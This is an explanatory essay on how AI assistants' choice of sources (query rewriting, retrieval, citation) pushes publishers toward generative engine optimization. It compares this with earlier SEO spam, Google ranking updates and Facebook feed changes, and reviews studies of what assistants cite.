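# How AI Assistants' Choice of Sources Changes What People Publish

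## How can an AI assistant change what people publish?

An AI assistant answers questions in prose and can search the web for sources. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the AI summaries that search engines place above their lists of links. Research papers often call these systems "generative engines". When an assistant searches, it finds web pages, draws on some of them and links to a few as sources. These links are called citations.

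A publisher is anyone who puts content online and wants others to find it, such as a newspaper, shop, blogger, agency, or forum poster. Publishers who notice that assistants keep citing a certain sort of page have a reason to produce that sort of page. If enough of them do so, an assistant that only reads the web can still change what it finds there the next time it searches.

How much AI assistants change what people publish depends on how many people get their information through them. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) found that 60% of US adults, and 72% of those under 30, say they read these summaries. Search Engine Journal, citing other Pew figures, reported that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had reworded the question in between. Their main purpose was searching for information.

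### From a question to a citation

Suppose a traveller with a dog and an early ferry to catch asks an assistant where to stay near the harbour in the invented town of Port Ellery. The Heron, a fictional nine-room hotel there, takes dogs, but its web page has only a photograph, a phone number and two paragraphs about the sea view.

A source preference is a regular tendency to retrieve, use or cite some kinds of page over others, whether or not anyone designed it. It can arise at several points between the question and the answer, the first of which comes before any search. Claude decides when to search, according to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude. If it answers without searching, it can only name hotels it learned about in training, and the Heron is probably not among them.

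If the assistant does search, it rarely uses the traveller's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, can draw on the person's rough location and saved memories to word them, and may send narrower queries after seeing the first results. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers streamed back during several thousand answers between March and July 2026. GPT-5.5 in its quick "Instant" mode issued an average of 1.45 queries per answer, while GPT-5.4 in its slower "Thinking" mode issued almost 12, spread over about three rounds of searching. In the runs where the queries were visible, neither model ever searched for the question exactly as the person had worded it.

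The way an assistant rewrites a question into search queries can favour some pages over others. When the question was in Chinese, about 70% of the GPT-5.5 runs searched only in English, which presumably puts Chinese-language pages at a disadvantage before they are compared with other pages. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface, which shows the queries and the results. The model added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not named to 28%. If the assistant turns the traveller's question into "dog-friendly hotels Port Ellery ferry 2026", two paragraphs about the sea view will match that query poorly.

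In the next step, retrieval, the assistant's search system fetches candidate pages. It can only fetch pages within its reach, so OpenAI asks site owners to admit its search crawler, the program that collects pages for the index. *Introducing ChatGPT search*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the feature, also mentions outside search providers and content that partner publishers supply directly, so commercial arrangements can introduce a preference too. OpenAI discloses little about how it orders results, beyond saying that it uses "multiple factors" and guarantees nobody a placement. The results differ from Google's. In Chen and Koudas's test, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although half of them came from websites that did appear there.

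The model then reads some of the search results. The text available to it while writing is its context, and the system can filter the results before adding them to that context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes a version in which Claude writes and runs code to filter them. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own list, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Part of that gap comes from reading order alone. When Chen and Koudas showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. Where it occurs, the effect gives highly ranked pages a further advantage, regardless of what they contain.

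Finally, the assistant writes the answer and cites only a minority of the candidate pages. For GPT-5.5, Jiang and colleagues counted roughly 23 main candidate pages and 6.5 citations per answer, including supporting pages grouped under a cited one. Chen and Koudas, using a different model and a stricter count, found 26 candidates and 3 citations. All 22,315 citations they checked led to pages that ChatGPT's search had returned, so a page that the search misses won't be cited, however good it is.

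A citation is also an imperfect record of influence. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) treats the selection of a page and its effect on the answer's wording and structure as separate quantities. An assistant can also name a business without citing any page that mentions it. When ChatGPT mentioned brands that the question had not named, 46% of those mentions had no cited page that named the brand. The Heron might therefore get a link but hardly affect the advice, or be recommended without a link.

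### Round the loop

The loop starts when the assistant selects some pages. Publishers see or guess what it selected and change their content. The assistant then retrieves the changed content, and developers may later train a new model on it.

In Port Ellery, the assistant recommends a rival, the Anchor, and cites its website. The Heron's owner hears this from a guest and asks the assistant the same question on four evenings. She gets four somewhat different answers, which is normal. In Jiang and colleagues' recordings, 44.5% of the pages that GPT-5.5 retrieved for a question turned up in only one of 20 runs. But the Anchor keeps appearing, and its page has a paragraph headed "Dogs" and gives the walking time to the ferry. She concludes that the assistant chooses pages with details like these.

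She may be wrong about what assistants select, because she sees only their answers, not the queries, the candidate pages or the ranking. Even Chen and Koudas, who could see all of these, found that the match between a page's text and the queries explained little of the ranking; the rest reflected signals they could not observe. Other publishers get their theories from consultants, monitoring software or blog posts. Whether a theory is correct hardly matters to the loop, because publishers change their pages to fit it either way, at least until they notice that the changes aren't working.

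The owner edits her page so that AI assistants are more likely to retrieve, cite or repeat it. Changing content in this way is called generative engine optimization (GEO). The older practice of search engine optimization (SEO), which goes back to the 1990s, means changing pages, or the links that lead to them, so that they rank higher in search results. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the newer term in November 2023 and tested several ways to rewrite a page. The researchers argued that a page's average position measures its visibility in a list of search results, but not in an assistant's answer, which combines sources in one text, at different lengths and in different places. Their simplest replacement divides the number of words in the sentences that cite a page by the number of words in the whole answer. If sentences totalling 30 words in a 120-word answer cite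 the Heron's page, the page's visibility is 0.25. A second version gives more weight to sentences near the top.

Some weeks later, the crawler has picked up the new page, and the assistant gives the Heron's name to a traveller with a dog. Now the Anchor's owner is curious. A guesthouse up the hill copies both hotels, and a travel blogger compiles a list of dog-friendly places near the ferry because lists seem to do well. By then the assistant is choosing from a different set of pages, even though its software may not have changed.

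Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this part of the loop. A language model ranks a pool of documents. A statistical procedure compares the top tenth with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length or the density of statistics, and picks the five that best separate the two groups. A second model rewrites a random share of the lower-ranked documents, about 29% in each round, to bring them closer to the top tenth's average on those five features. The documents are then ranked again. The ranking model stays fixed, and the simulated creators don't plan ahead or consider what competitors might do next. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, these conditions are simpler than the hotel owner's, because her evidence is late, patchy and noisy. The simulation does show that a whole population of documents can start to change without anyone coordinating it.

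Training is the slowest and least certain step. OpenAI runs one crawler for search and another for material that may go into training its models. A website can admit the first and refuse the second, but if it admits both, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes. Anthropic also has a separate training crawler, and on October 30, 2026 it began honouring a general "no AI training" signal that site owners can set. If a training crawler collects the Heron's page, a later model might link the hotel's name with dogs and ferries and include it in its own searches. There is some evidence that models search for brands they would recommend anyway. ChatGPT included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases when the model, asked the same question without search, would have recommended that brand, and in 11% of cases otherwise. Chen and Koudas hypothesize, but do not test, that publishers can deliberately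 put a name into a model's memory. Hundreds of pages repeating the same claim might do this, but one page about nine rooms probably won't.

### Pressure without a plan

Optimization pressure is the push on content that arises when a selection rule rewards some features and publishers compete for the reward. It works entirely through people's choices. The Heron's owner has never spoken to anyone at OpenAI, and nobody there has an opinion about how hotels should describe their dog policy. A rule can also reward features that nobody intended it to reward. Probably nobody set out to make ChatGPT search in English for people who write in Chinese, but a publisher in Shanghai who noticed this would have a good reason to publish an English edition.

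Keeping the rule secret does not remove the pressure on publishers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that information about an evaluation tends to leak through the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favours insiders over everyone else. Random variation in citations reduces the pressure more effectively. If citations looked entirely random, publishers could learn nothing from them, and citations do change a good deal. Differences in how often ChatGPT cited pages on the same website shared about 40% of their variation with the differences two weeks later, and 14% with those ten weeks later. Publishers therefore have a pattern to follow, but it may have changed by the time they publish a new page.

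Goodhart's law describes what the pressure does to quality. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that he was thinking of monetary measures that broke down after central banks made them targets. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) dealt with audits of British universities.

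Hotel websites in Port Ellery illustrate the law. Before anyone was trying to please an assistant, a page that gave the walking time to the ferry was usually written by an owner who thought about her guests, so the detail was a fair sign of a well-run hotel. Once every hotel's web designer routinely adds a walking time, the detail still helps travellers, but it is no longer a sign of a well-run hotel.

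*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, follows the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in listing four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. The measure may be only loosely tied to the goal, so that choosing by it alone picks some wrong candidates, as when a basketball coach drafts players purely by height (regressional). Hard optimization may push the measure into a range where it no longer tracks the goal, as when a few figures make a page informative but sixty make it unreadable (extremal). The measure and the goal may share a cause, so that raising the measure directly does not advance the goal (causal). Or other people may exploit the measure for their own aims (adversarial). All four can happen when people publish for AI assistants, but the causal kind is the most common. For example, thoughtful owners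 write thorough pages, but an owner does not become more thoughtful by making a page more thorough.

### Improvement, cosmetic change and deception

Strathern's sentence is too strong as a forecast. How far a measure decays depends on what people have to do to score well on it, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's model makes this exact. In the model, someone divides a limited amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only features that these actions raise, with diminishing returns. In their classroom example, a student can study, which raises both the test score and the homework score, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers. Studying is what the teacher wanted, so not every response to a grading scheme is "gaming". But if the student can get better scores by moving hours from studying to the other two actions, no grading scheme that rewards higher scores will get the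 student to spend those hours studying.

The hotel owner has to make the same tradeoff. Suppose an hour of rewording improves her page's match with the queries that assistants write by three points, while an hour spent on the hotel itself improves it by one point, because happier guests eventually write reviews. If she has ten free hours, she can gain thirty points by rewording the page or ten by improving the hotel.

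Discussions of GEO tend to conflate three responses that should be kept separate: honest improvement, cosmetic change and deception. Honest improvement leaves the reader better off, as when the Heron starts taking dogs or its page finally mentions that it does. Publishing a true and useful fact counts, even if the owner's only motive was to win a citation. Cosmetic change alters the features that a selection rule responds to without telling the reader anything new, as when the owner rewrites her two paragraphs as eight questions and answers or adds "dog-friendly" to every heading. Deception gives the reader a false belief, for example by describing a twenty-minute walk as three minutes or posting reviews by guests who never came. Putting a new date on a page that nobody has revised is a minor form of deception.

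Research on strategic classification, the study of how people respond to automated decisions about them, often groups padding with falsehood. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) describes earlier work as concerned mainly with "manipulation", meaning any change to observable features that leaves a person's true qualification unchanged. Its examples include cosmetic résumé edits and cheating on a test. This grouping suits an employer who only wants to know whether a score is reliable, but it suits the web less well, because a padded page wastes a traveller's time while a false one can make her miss a ferry.

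The line between improving a page and padding it is not sharp. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education scholar Daniel Koretz, who sorted the ways teachers prepare pupils for tests into seven kinds. Supporters of testing want teachers to work more effectively, teach more and work harder, and nobody wants them to cheat, but reallocation, alignment and coaching lie somewhere in between. Some changes to web pages also fall in between. Eight questions and answers may be padding to one reader and a convenience to another who is reading on a phone at a bus stop. Google's guide for website owners distinguishes useful content from content made to manipulate its results. The difference between improvement and deception is clearer in principle but can be harder to detect. An assistant that has only the page to go on cannot tell whether "Three minutes from the ferry" is true.

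## How did search rankings and social feeds change what people published?

Publishers were adapting to selection rules long before people asked chatbots for recommendations, because Google's rankings and Facebook's news feed determined which pages and posts millions of people saw. Several of these older cases have run for years, long enough to show how the platform responded to publishers' changes and what publishers did next.

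A feed or search engine can show different content even when people are publishing the same things as before. If Facebook's feed fills up with angry posts, people may be writing angrier posts, or the feed may be showing more of the angry posts they already wrote. To tell which, a researcher has to compare what people published before and after a ranking rule changed, and preferably also look at similar content that never depended on the rule. The two studies that do this best are both about newspapers on Facebook. The evidence for search is patchier.

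### Keywords and links

Early search engines judged a page largely by its words. Google also treated links from other sites as a sign of quality. Publishers could add both words and links without improving their pages. Some used keyword stuffing, which means repeating popular search terms until a page is barely readable. Others used link schemes, such as buying links or setting up extra websites only to link to the one that makes money. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reported in *Web Spam Taxonomy* that such tricks had recently increased dramatically and said they were degrading search results. They defined web spamming as actions meant to mislead search engines into ranking a page higher than it deserves, but this definition doesn't specify who decides what a page deserves.

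Google's best-known countermeasure was an update of April 2012, nicknamed Penguin. Google (2012) expected a regular user to notice the difference in about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones, since spam was heavier in some languages. One of its examples was a page of "spun" text, reworded (usually with software) until it made no sense, with links unrelated to the text around them. Google would not disclose the signals it used, because it did not want to help people get round them.

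A page that repeats "cheap ferry hotel" eleven times in a paragraph was clearly written for search engines, not human readers. It is much harder to know how much of the web looked like this, or how many otherwise honest publishers added only a few extra keywords. Spammers also used less obvious methods. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that publishes for AI assistants, lists earlier research on private blog networks and on promotional text that spammers had injected into reputable Chinese websites.

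### Content farms and the Panda update

Content farms looked at what people were typing into Google and produced cheap articles to match. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gave eHow as an example. An eHow article on a popular question might be accurate and even answer the question, but it was published because people were searching for it.

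In February 2011 Google launched an update, later known as Panda, that noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of US queries. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced lower rankings for sites that copied others or added little of use, and higher ones for sites with original research, in-depth reports and thoughtful analysis. Google had an independent check in data from a browser extension it had just released, which let people block sites from their own results. Panda did not use this data, but it affected 84% of the several dozen domains that people blocked most.

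Two months later, Google (2011) extended Panda to all its English-language users and, in some cases, began using data on which sites people had blocked to rank results. This may well have improved the results, but it also made the data less reliable as a check, because competitors had a reason to block a site once doing so could lower its rank.

Some content farms shrank. Search Influence's *Google "Farmer" Update*, a blog post by an SEO agency, reported that the site Mahalo laid off 10% of its staff and stopped producing written content after its rankings fell. Other businesses produced more text. Poynter (2011), drawing on an NPR story, described One Way Furniture, a Long Island retailer whose generic product descriptions also appeared on many other sites. Fearing for its ranking, the retailer paid a freelancer $1 per listing to give the descriptions "more romance", and she wrote about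 20 an hour. Google's Matt Cutts had told NPR that Panda was meant to encourage more individual care and attention. The new descriptions were unique to the shop, but at three minutes each they presumably reflected little knowledge of the furniture.

The shop is a good example of a publisher responding to a ranking change because its reason for rewriting is clear, but it is only one shop. Google's figures on affected queries and the layoffs at Mahalo don't show whether the web as a whole gained more careful writing or more one-dollar romance.

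### "Best anvils"

An affiliate link earns its publisher a commission when a reader follows it to a shop or buys something there. A page of affiliate links that ranks high in searches for "best headphones" can therefore earn a lot of money, whether or not its publisher has tried any headphones. To study such pages, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, made 7,392 queries by putting "best" in front of product categories from two public lists. Between August 2022 and September 2023, they repeatedly collected the top 20 results for each query from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results.

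For comparison, they ran the queries through ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages from a large 2022 web crawl by how well their words match the query. Hardly any publisher would bother to optimize for it. Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of Google's results, 42% of Bing's and 41% of DuckDuckGo's, compared with 18% of ChatNoir's. The figure for the whole crawl was 2.35%, but most web pages aren't product reviews, so ChatNoir is the fairer comparison.

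Even that comparison probably overstates the effect of SEO. The researchers classified 54% of Google's results as reviews, but only 39% of ChatNoir's. For every 100 review pages, Google therefore returned about 54 pages with affiliate links and ChatNoir about 46. This adjustment is crude because some affiliate pages aren't reviews, but it suggests that Google returned more affiliate pages than ChatNoir largely because it was better at finding relevant pages. Bing's figure is still much higher, at about 71.

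Pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links and a more repetitive vocabulary on average. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99. Because this figure is based on averages over enormous numbers of pages, it cannot predict where any one page will rank, as Bevendorff and colleagues point out.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results after an update, and affiliate pages then slowly became more common again until the next one. By the end, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, but the pages' vocabulary had become more repetitive on all the commercial search engines. Google told Fast Company that the study looked "narrowly at product review content". It did, and the researchers chose that content because the conflict between earning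 a commission and giving honest advice is so strong there.

The study measured what search engines returned, so most of its numbers don't show whether publishers wrote different things or search engines selected different pages. But some sites did change what they published, switching from apparently genuine reviews to masses of copied Amazon search results. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the sites that appeared most often in the results. Bevendorff and colleagues took this as a hint that adding a low-quality review section to an established site pays well.

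Newer evidence also suggests that ranking updates have limited effects on the quality of results. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) followed Google's results through three core updates and two spam updates and reports no large effect on the average quality of the domains, although averages could hide changes for particular kinds of query. Only 35.7% of the addresses that Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still returned for it in March 2024. Apparently, many pages can enter or leave the results without changing their overall quality much.

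### Short answers and readable pages

Google also influenced the layout of pages. A featured snippet is a short passage that Google takes from one page and displays above the ordinary results. To be chosen, a page needed a passage that made sense on its own, so SEO guides told publishers to put a question in a heading and answer it directly below in a few dozen words. This is a close precedent for writing for AI assistants, which also extract passages from pages. But the advice is weak evidence that snippets changed page layouts, because it doesn't show how many publishers followed it, and question-and-answer pages existed long before snippets.

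A traveller who wants to know whether a hotel takes dogs may well prefer the short answer. Google has long argued that good SEO helps readers in this way. In the Penguin announcement, it said that good SEO makes sites faster, easier to use and more accessible, and gets publishers to replace industry jargon with the words that normal people search for. The argument is sound, although Google has an interest in describing its influence kindly. The Heron's owner did not mention dogs on her page until she thought about being found.

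The best example is Google's 2015 change to its mobile search rankings. Early that year, Google announced that searches on phones would soon favour pages that people could read without zooming and whose links were far enough apart to tap. Google's *Ranking change to help you find mobile-friendly sites rolling out today* (2015) reported that the proportion of mobile-friendly sites rose by 4.7 percentage points in the two months after the announcement. There was no comparison group, and many publishers would have redesigned their sites anyway as their visitors moved to phones. But the increase came before the new ranking took effect, so if the announcement contributed, publishers were responding to the promise of a higher ranking.

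In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the easiest way to score well on phone readability was more or less the effort that Google wanted, because readability is hard to fake. A shop can much more easily make its furniture descriptions unique without helping the customer.

### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal company documents, described the points system behind the change. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve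 users' well-being. The documents show that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts.

That list of points does not distinguish friendly comments from furious ones. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was doing best. One post about things white people say had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, but used what worked.

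People rarely admit that they changed their posts because of the ranking. But the Polish figure is the team's own estimate, and both politicians and publishers had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%. But the period measured began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking, and the clashes alone could explain the increase.

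Other studies confirm that Facebook's feed changed but don't establish whether people changed what they posted. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found an immediate, very large and lasting change in the fraction of political posts in users' feeds. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, even though the Democratic parties posted more often. Facebook's ranking could have produced both results even if the posts themselves had not changed.

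Facebook's data scientists proposed fixes. In spring 2020 the company removed the boost that civic and health posts got if they were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after the change reduced false content in tests. Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change more widely if it would reduce engagement. In 2021 Facebook began testing a feed that gave less weight to the comments and shares that political posts were likely to attract, and in July 2022 it announced that this change was in effect. News then lost visibility along with politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers that decline, which came before the company reversed the policy in 2025.

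### Print editions as a comparison

Newspapers are useful for studying the effects of Facebook's ranking because, unlike most websites, they also have a print edition, which Facebook does not rank. If a newspaper's Facebook posts change after a new ranking rule and its print edition does not, the rule is a likely cause. In this natural experiment, researchers use the rule change, which they did not arrange, much as they would use a treatment in a trial.

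Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, studied two changes to Facebook's feed, in December 2013 and August 2014, that were meant to show people more high-quality news and fewer uninformative posts. After the changes, German newspapers' posts about substantive political issues increased by about 30% relative to print editions. The newspapers also covered the parties more evenly, mainly by posting more about the Left Party, which they had neglected. They gave Facebook users more of the news that the changes were meant to promote, though some of the additional posts may have linked to stories they would have written anyway.

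Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, studied the July 2022 change by comparing the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major US newspapers. Shen scored a headline's slant by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. One New York Times article had "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" in its Facebook headline and "Dismantling the Care Act" in its print headline. The Facebook headline scored as strongly left-leaning and the print headline as neutral, which suggests that the measure is rather crude, since "dismantling" is not a neutral word.

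Shen then compared the gap between the two versions before and after Facebook's announcement, giving more weight to stories with politically slanted print headlines, because the change should have affected those most. The regression was

|s − p| = outlet effect + date effect + b₀|p| + b₁(After × |p|) + error,

where s is the slant of the Facebook post, p is the slant of the print headline and "After" is 1 once Facebook had made the announcement and 0 before. In the three weeks on either side, b₀ was 0.71 and b₁ was −0.30. In other words, one extra point of slant in print went with an extra gap of 0.71 points before the announcement and 0.41 afterwards. Newspapers had moved their Facebook wording closer to print.

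Several checks support this reading. Neither the gap in emotional tone nor the number of posts per day changed. Average views fell by about 27%, while comments and shares per view held steady, so readers' tastes had probably not shifted. Shen also found no effect when repeating the analysis for random dates without an announcement. But the estimate was smaller over four weeks (−0.21), so the effect may have been fading, and its statistical uncertainty is hard to judge from only eleven newspapers. Shen also estimates that about 90% of the extra online slant would disappear if Facebook's algorithm stopped amplifying it. That figure depends on a model of how readers, editors and the algorithm behave, so it deserves less confidence than the before-and-after comparison.

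These two studies are the best evidence that a ranking rule changed what real publishers put out. The mobile-friendly update is the next best, because we know its date and how many sites changed, but there is no comparison group. The Polish party and the furniture shop usefully gave their reasons, but they are only two publishers. Keyword stuffing is evidence that publishers were trying to influence rankings, but not of how many did so. The affiliate study ranks near the bottom despite its 6.6 million search results, because it was designed to measure what search engines show. Featured snippets are the weakest evidence. Controlled experiments can establish cause more cleanly. *Driving the Herd* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2021) did so with ranking competitions in which a search engine steered the length and wording of the entries.

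### From a list of links to one answer

Publishers who depend on being found have much the same motives whether a search engine, a feed or an assistant chooses what people see. They will probably look for the easiest tactic that works and try again after each countermeasure. But while someone who searches for a hotel gets a list and can leave a page that looks dubious, an assistant's user reads one answer after the assistant has done the comparing. Older search spam ultimately had to persuade a human visitor, often by making many sources look independent, whereas generative engines add a route that, as *GEOHunter* puts it, "needs no reader at all". Keyword stuffing used to drive away some of the visitors it attracted, but that risk disappears when only an assistant reads the page. However, publishers probably have less reason to repeat one exact phrase when a language model understands synonyms.

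Assistants send publishers fewer visitors than search engines do, which changes who gains from being selected. A reviewer who lives on affiliate commissions earns nothing from a citation that nobody clicks, but a hotel or a mattress company can profit from a mention alone. A growing share of the money for optimization may therefore come from companies with something to sell rather than from publishers who depend on visits.

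The cost of responding has changed even more. At One Way Furniture's 2011 rate, 10,000 new product descriptions would have cost $10,000 and taken the freelancer 500 hours. A cheap language model can write them in an afternoon for a few dollars, and rewrite them all next month if the shop hears that assistants now select a different kind of description.

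## What do AI assistants reward in a source?

ChatGPT's search often returns Reddit threads, but ChatGPT seldom cites them. In Chen and Koudas's test, the odds of a Reddit thread being cited were only 0.3 times those of other pages at the same rank in the search results. Publishers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether ChatGPT favours forums, depending on whether they looked only at search results or only at citations. A claim about what assistants "like" means little unless it specifies whether the assistant is retrieving a page, citing it, or using its content in the answer.

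### Different pages from ordinary search

One way to look for a preference is to compare the sources an assistant uses with the results an ordinary search engine returns for the same questions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11,500 queries in December 2025. It compared Google's first page of ordinary results with the sources used by Gemini 2.5 Flash and by AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its ordinary results. The main measure was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Two lists of ten that share three pages score 3/17, or about 0.18.

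The overlap between AI Overviews and the ordinary results averaged 0.18. It was 0.16 between Gemini and the ordinary results, and only 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews, although Google makes all three. But in a sample of 100 queries, Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with those of either AI system. Publishers could mostly ignore that difference because few people used Bing.

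Google's AI systems cite popular websites somewhat less often than its ordinary search does. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the sources in ordinary results, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini's answers. The gap was wider for the source listed first, which came from one of those sites 52.7%, 40.0% and 32.6% of the time, respectively. Both AI systems also cited government and educational institutions less often than ordinary search did, and AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often.

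This pattern doesn't hold for every assistant. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI systems on 4,706 queries. Of the sites that AI Overviews drew on, 53% were missing from Google's top 10 results and 27% from the top 100. Perplexity's Sonar model also cited less popular sites than those in Google's results, with a median popularity rank of 5,647 against 2,352. But when GPT-4o could decide whether to search, it cited more popular sites than Google's, with a median rank of 1,124. It also cited less than one page per query on average, while Sonar cited 14, so small publishers had far fewer chances to be cited by GPT-4o.

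### Who counts as a third party?

*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), by Chen, Koudas and two others, found that assistants favour "earned" media, meaning coverage of a company on sites it does not control, such as reviews and news. Later papers repeatedly cite this finding. In US results for three product sectors, earned media made up 73% to 92% of the sources in AI search, compared with 45% to 52% in Google. Social media and forums supplied 11% to 15% of Google's sources and almost none of those in AI search.

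Chen and Koudas's newer data look quite different. When they asked about US home internet in the summer of 2026, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to internet providers' websites, while 83% of Gemini's went elsewhere, including 13% to Reddit. The topic may explain some of this, since a provider's site is a sensible place to look up its prices. The models had also changed, and neither set of questions is a random sample of what people ask.

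Researchers also disagree about what a third party is. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that of 149,912 citations in answers about tracked brands, 2.9% went to the brand's own site and 75.2% went to the sites of competitors, peers and vendors in the same line of business. Independent coverage had a much smaller share, with video and editorial media cited more than forums. Under this method, the Anchor's website counts as a third party when the Heron is the tracked brand. The Heron's owner might read that brands' own sites get about 3% of citations and give up on her page, even though the assistant may be citing mostly hotels' own pages.

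### Being cited and shaping the answer

*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* gives each cited page an influence score, based on 602 prompts to ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity:

influence = 0.20 × min(r/3, 1) + 0.15 × (1 − f) + 0.20 × p + 0.25 × s + 0.20 × o

Here r is the number of times the answer refers to the page, f is how far into the answer the first reference comes (from 0 to 1), and p is the share of paragraphs that refer to it. The last two terms compare wording, where s is the similarity in vocabulary, with more weight on rarer words, and o is the average overlap in two-word and three-word phrases. Suppose a four-paragraph answer refers to the Heron's page twice, in separate paragraphs, and the first reference comes a tenth of the way in. If s is 0.4 and o is 0.075, the page scores about 0.48.

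The pages an assistant cites most often are not always the ones its answers resemble most. Perplexity cited 16.4 pages per prompt, with an average influence of 0.06, while ChatGPT cited 6.9, with an average influence of 0.27. News sites were among the most frequently cited, but influence averaged 0.07 for cited news pages and 0.21 for cited encyclopedia pages. Pages with definitions, figures or comparisons had more influence than pages without them, while pages in question-and-answer format had slightly less than others. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), an audit by Huang and colleagues similarly found that generated summaries drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and that AI Overviews made little use of the social media posts they cited.

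However, the score measures resemblance, and an answer can resemble a source for reasons other than the model's use of it. Language models learn from encyclopedias during training, so an answer may sound like an encyclopedia page that the model barely used. An answer with fewer sources also has more room for each, which may explain part of ChatGPT's lead.

Length may make a page more influential but less likely to be cited. In one study, the most influential quarter of pages averaged 1,943 words, and the least influential quarter averaged 170. But in Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT was more likely to cite the shorter of two pages at the same rank. The two studies used different questions and models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

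### Asking a model to explain

Another approach is to have a language model work out the rules. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoGEO, a system that does this for thousands of questions.

For each question, a language model receives five pages from a fixed collection and writes an answer that cites them. AutoGEO calculates each page's visibility by adding up three measures from Aggarwal and colleagues, which reflect how much of the answer cites the page and how early. It then keeps the two pages with the largest difference in visibility. A second model, the "explainer", reads the question and both pages and gives reasons why the answering model probably preferred the more visible page. An "extractor" condenses these reasons into short insights. A "merger" combines the insights in batches, then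 combines the resulting lists until one is left. Finally, a "filter" removes rules from that list that are ambiguous or seem accidental.

For research questions, one rule is "State the key conclusion at the beginning of the document." Others are to cover all the main aspects of a topic, cite credible sources for factual claims, explain how and why things happen, and remove advertisements and navigation links. For shopping questions, the rules include giving model numbers and technical specifications, weighing pros and cons, and providing step-by-step instructions.

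Wu and colleagues extracted separate lists of rules for small versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude. For the same research questions, any two lists overlapped by 79% to 84%. Gemini's rules for shopping overlapped with its rules for more general questions by only 35% to 40%. This suggests that the rules depend more on the subject than on which company made the assistant.

But Gemini wrote the explanations for GPT's and Claude's choices as well as its own, which may be one reason the lists are so similar. Gemini was also told which page had won, and its instructions suggested factors to consider: directness, completeness, relevance, structure, specificity and conciseness. Many of the final rules closely resemble that list. A good check would be to tell Gemini that the losing page had won and see whether it produced equally convincing reasons.

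Pages rewritten to follow the rules gained visibility in the same setup, so the rules are at least partly right. They cannot explain which pages get retrieved, though, because the answering model had all five pages from the start.

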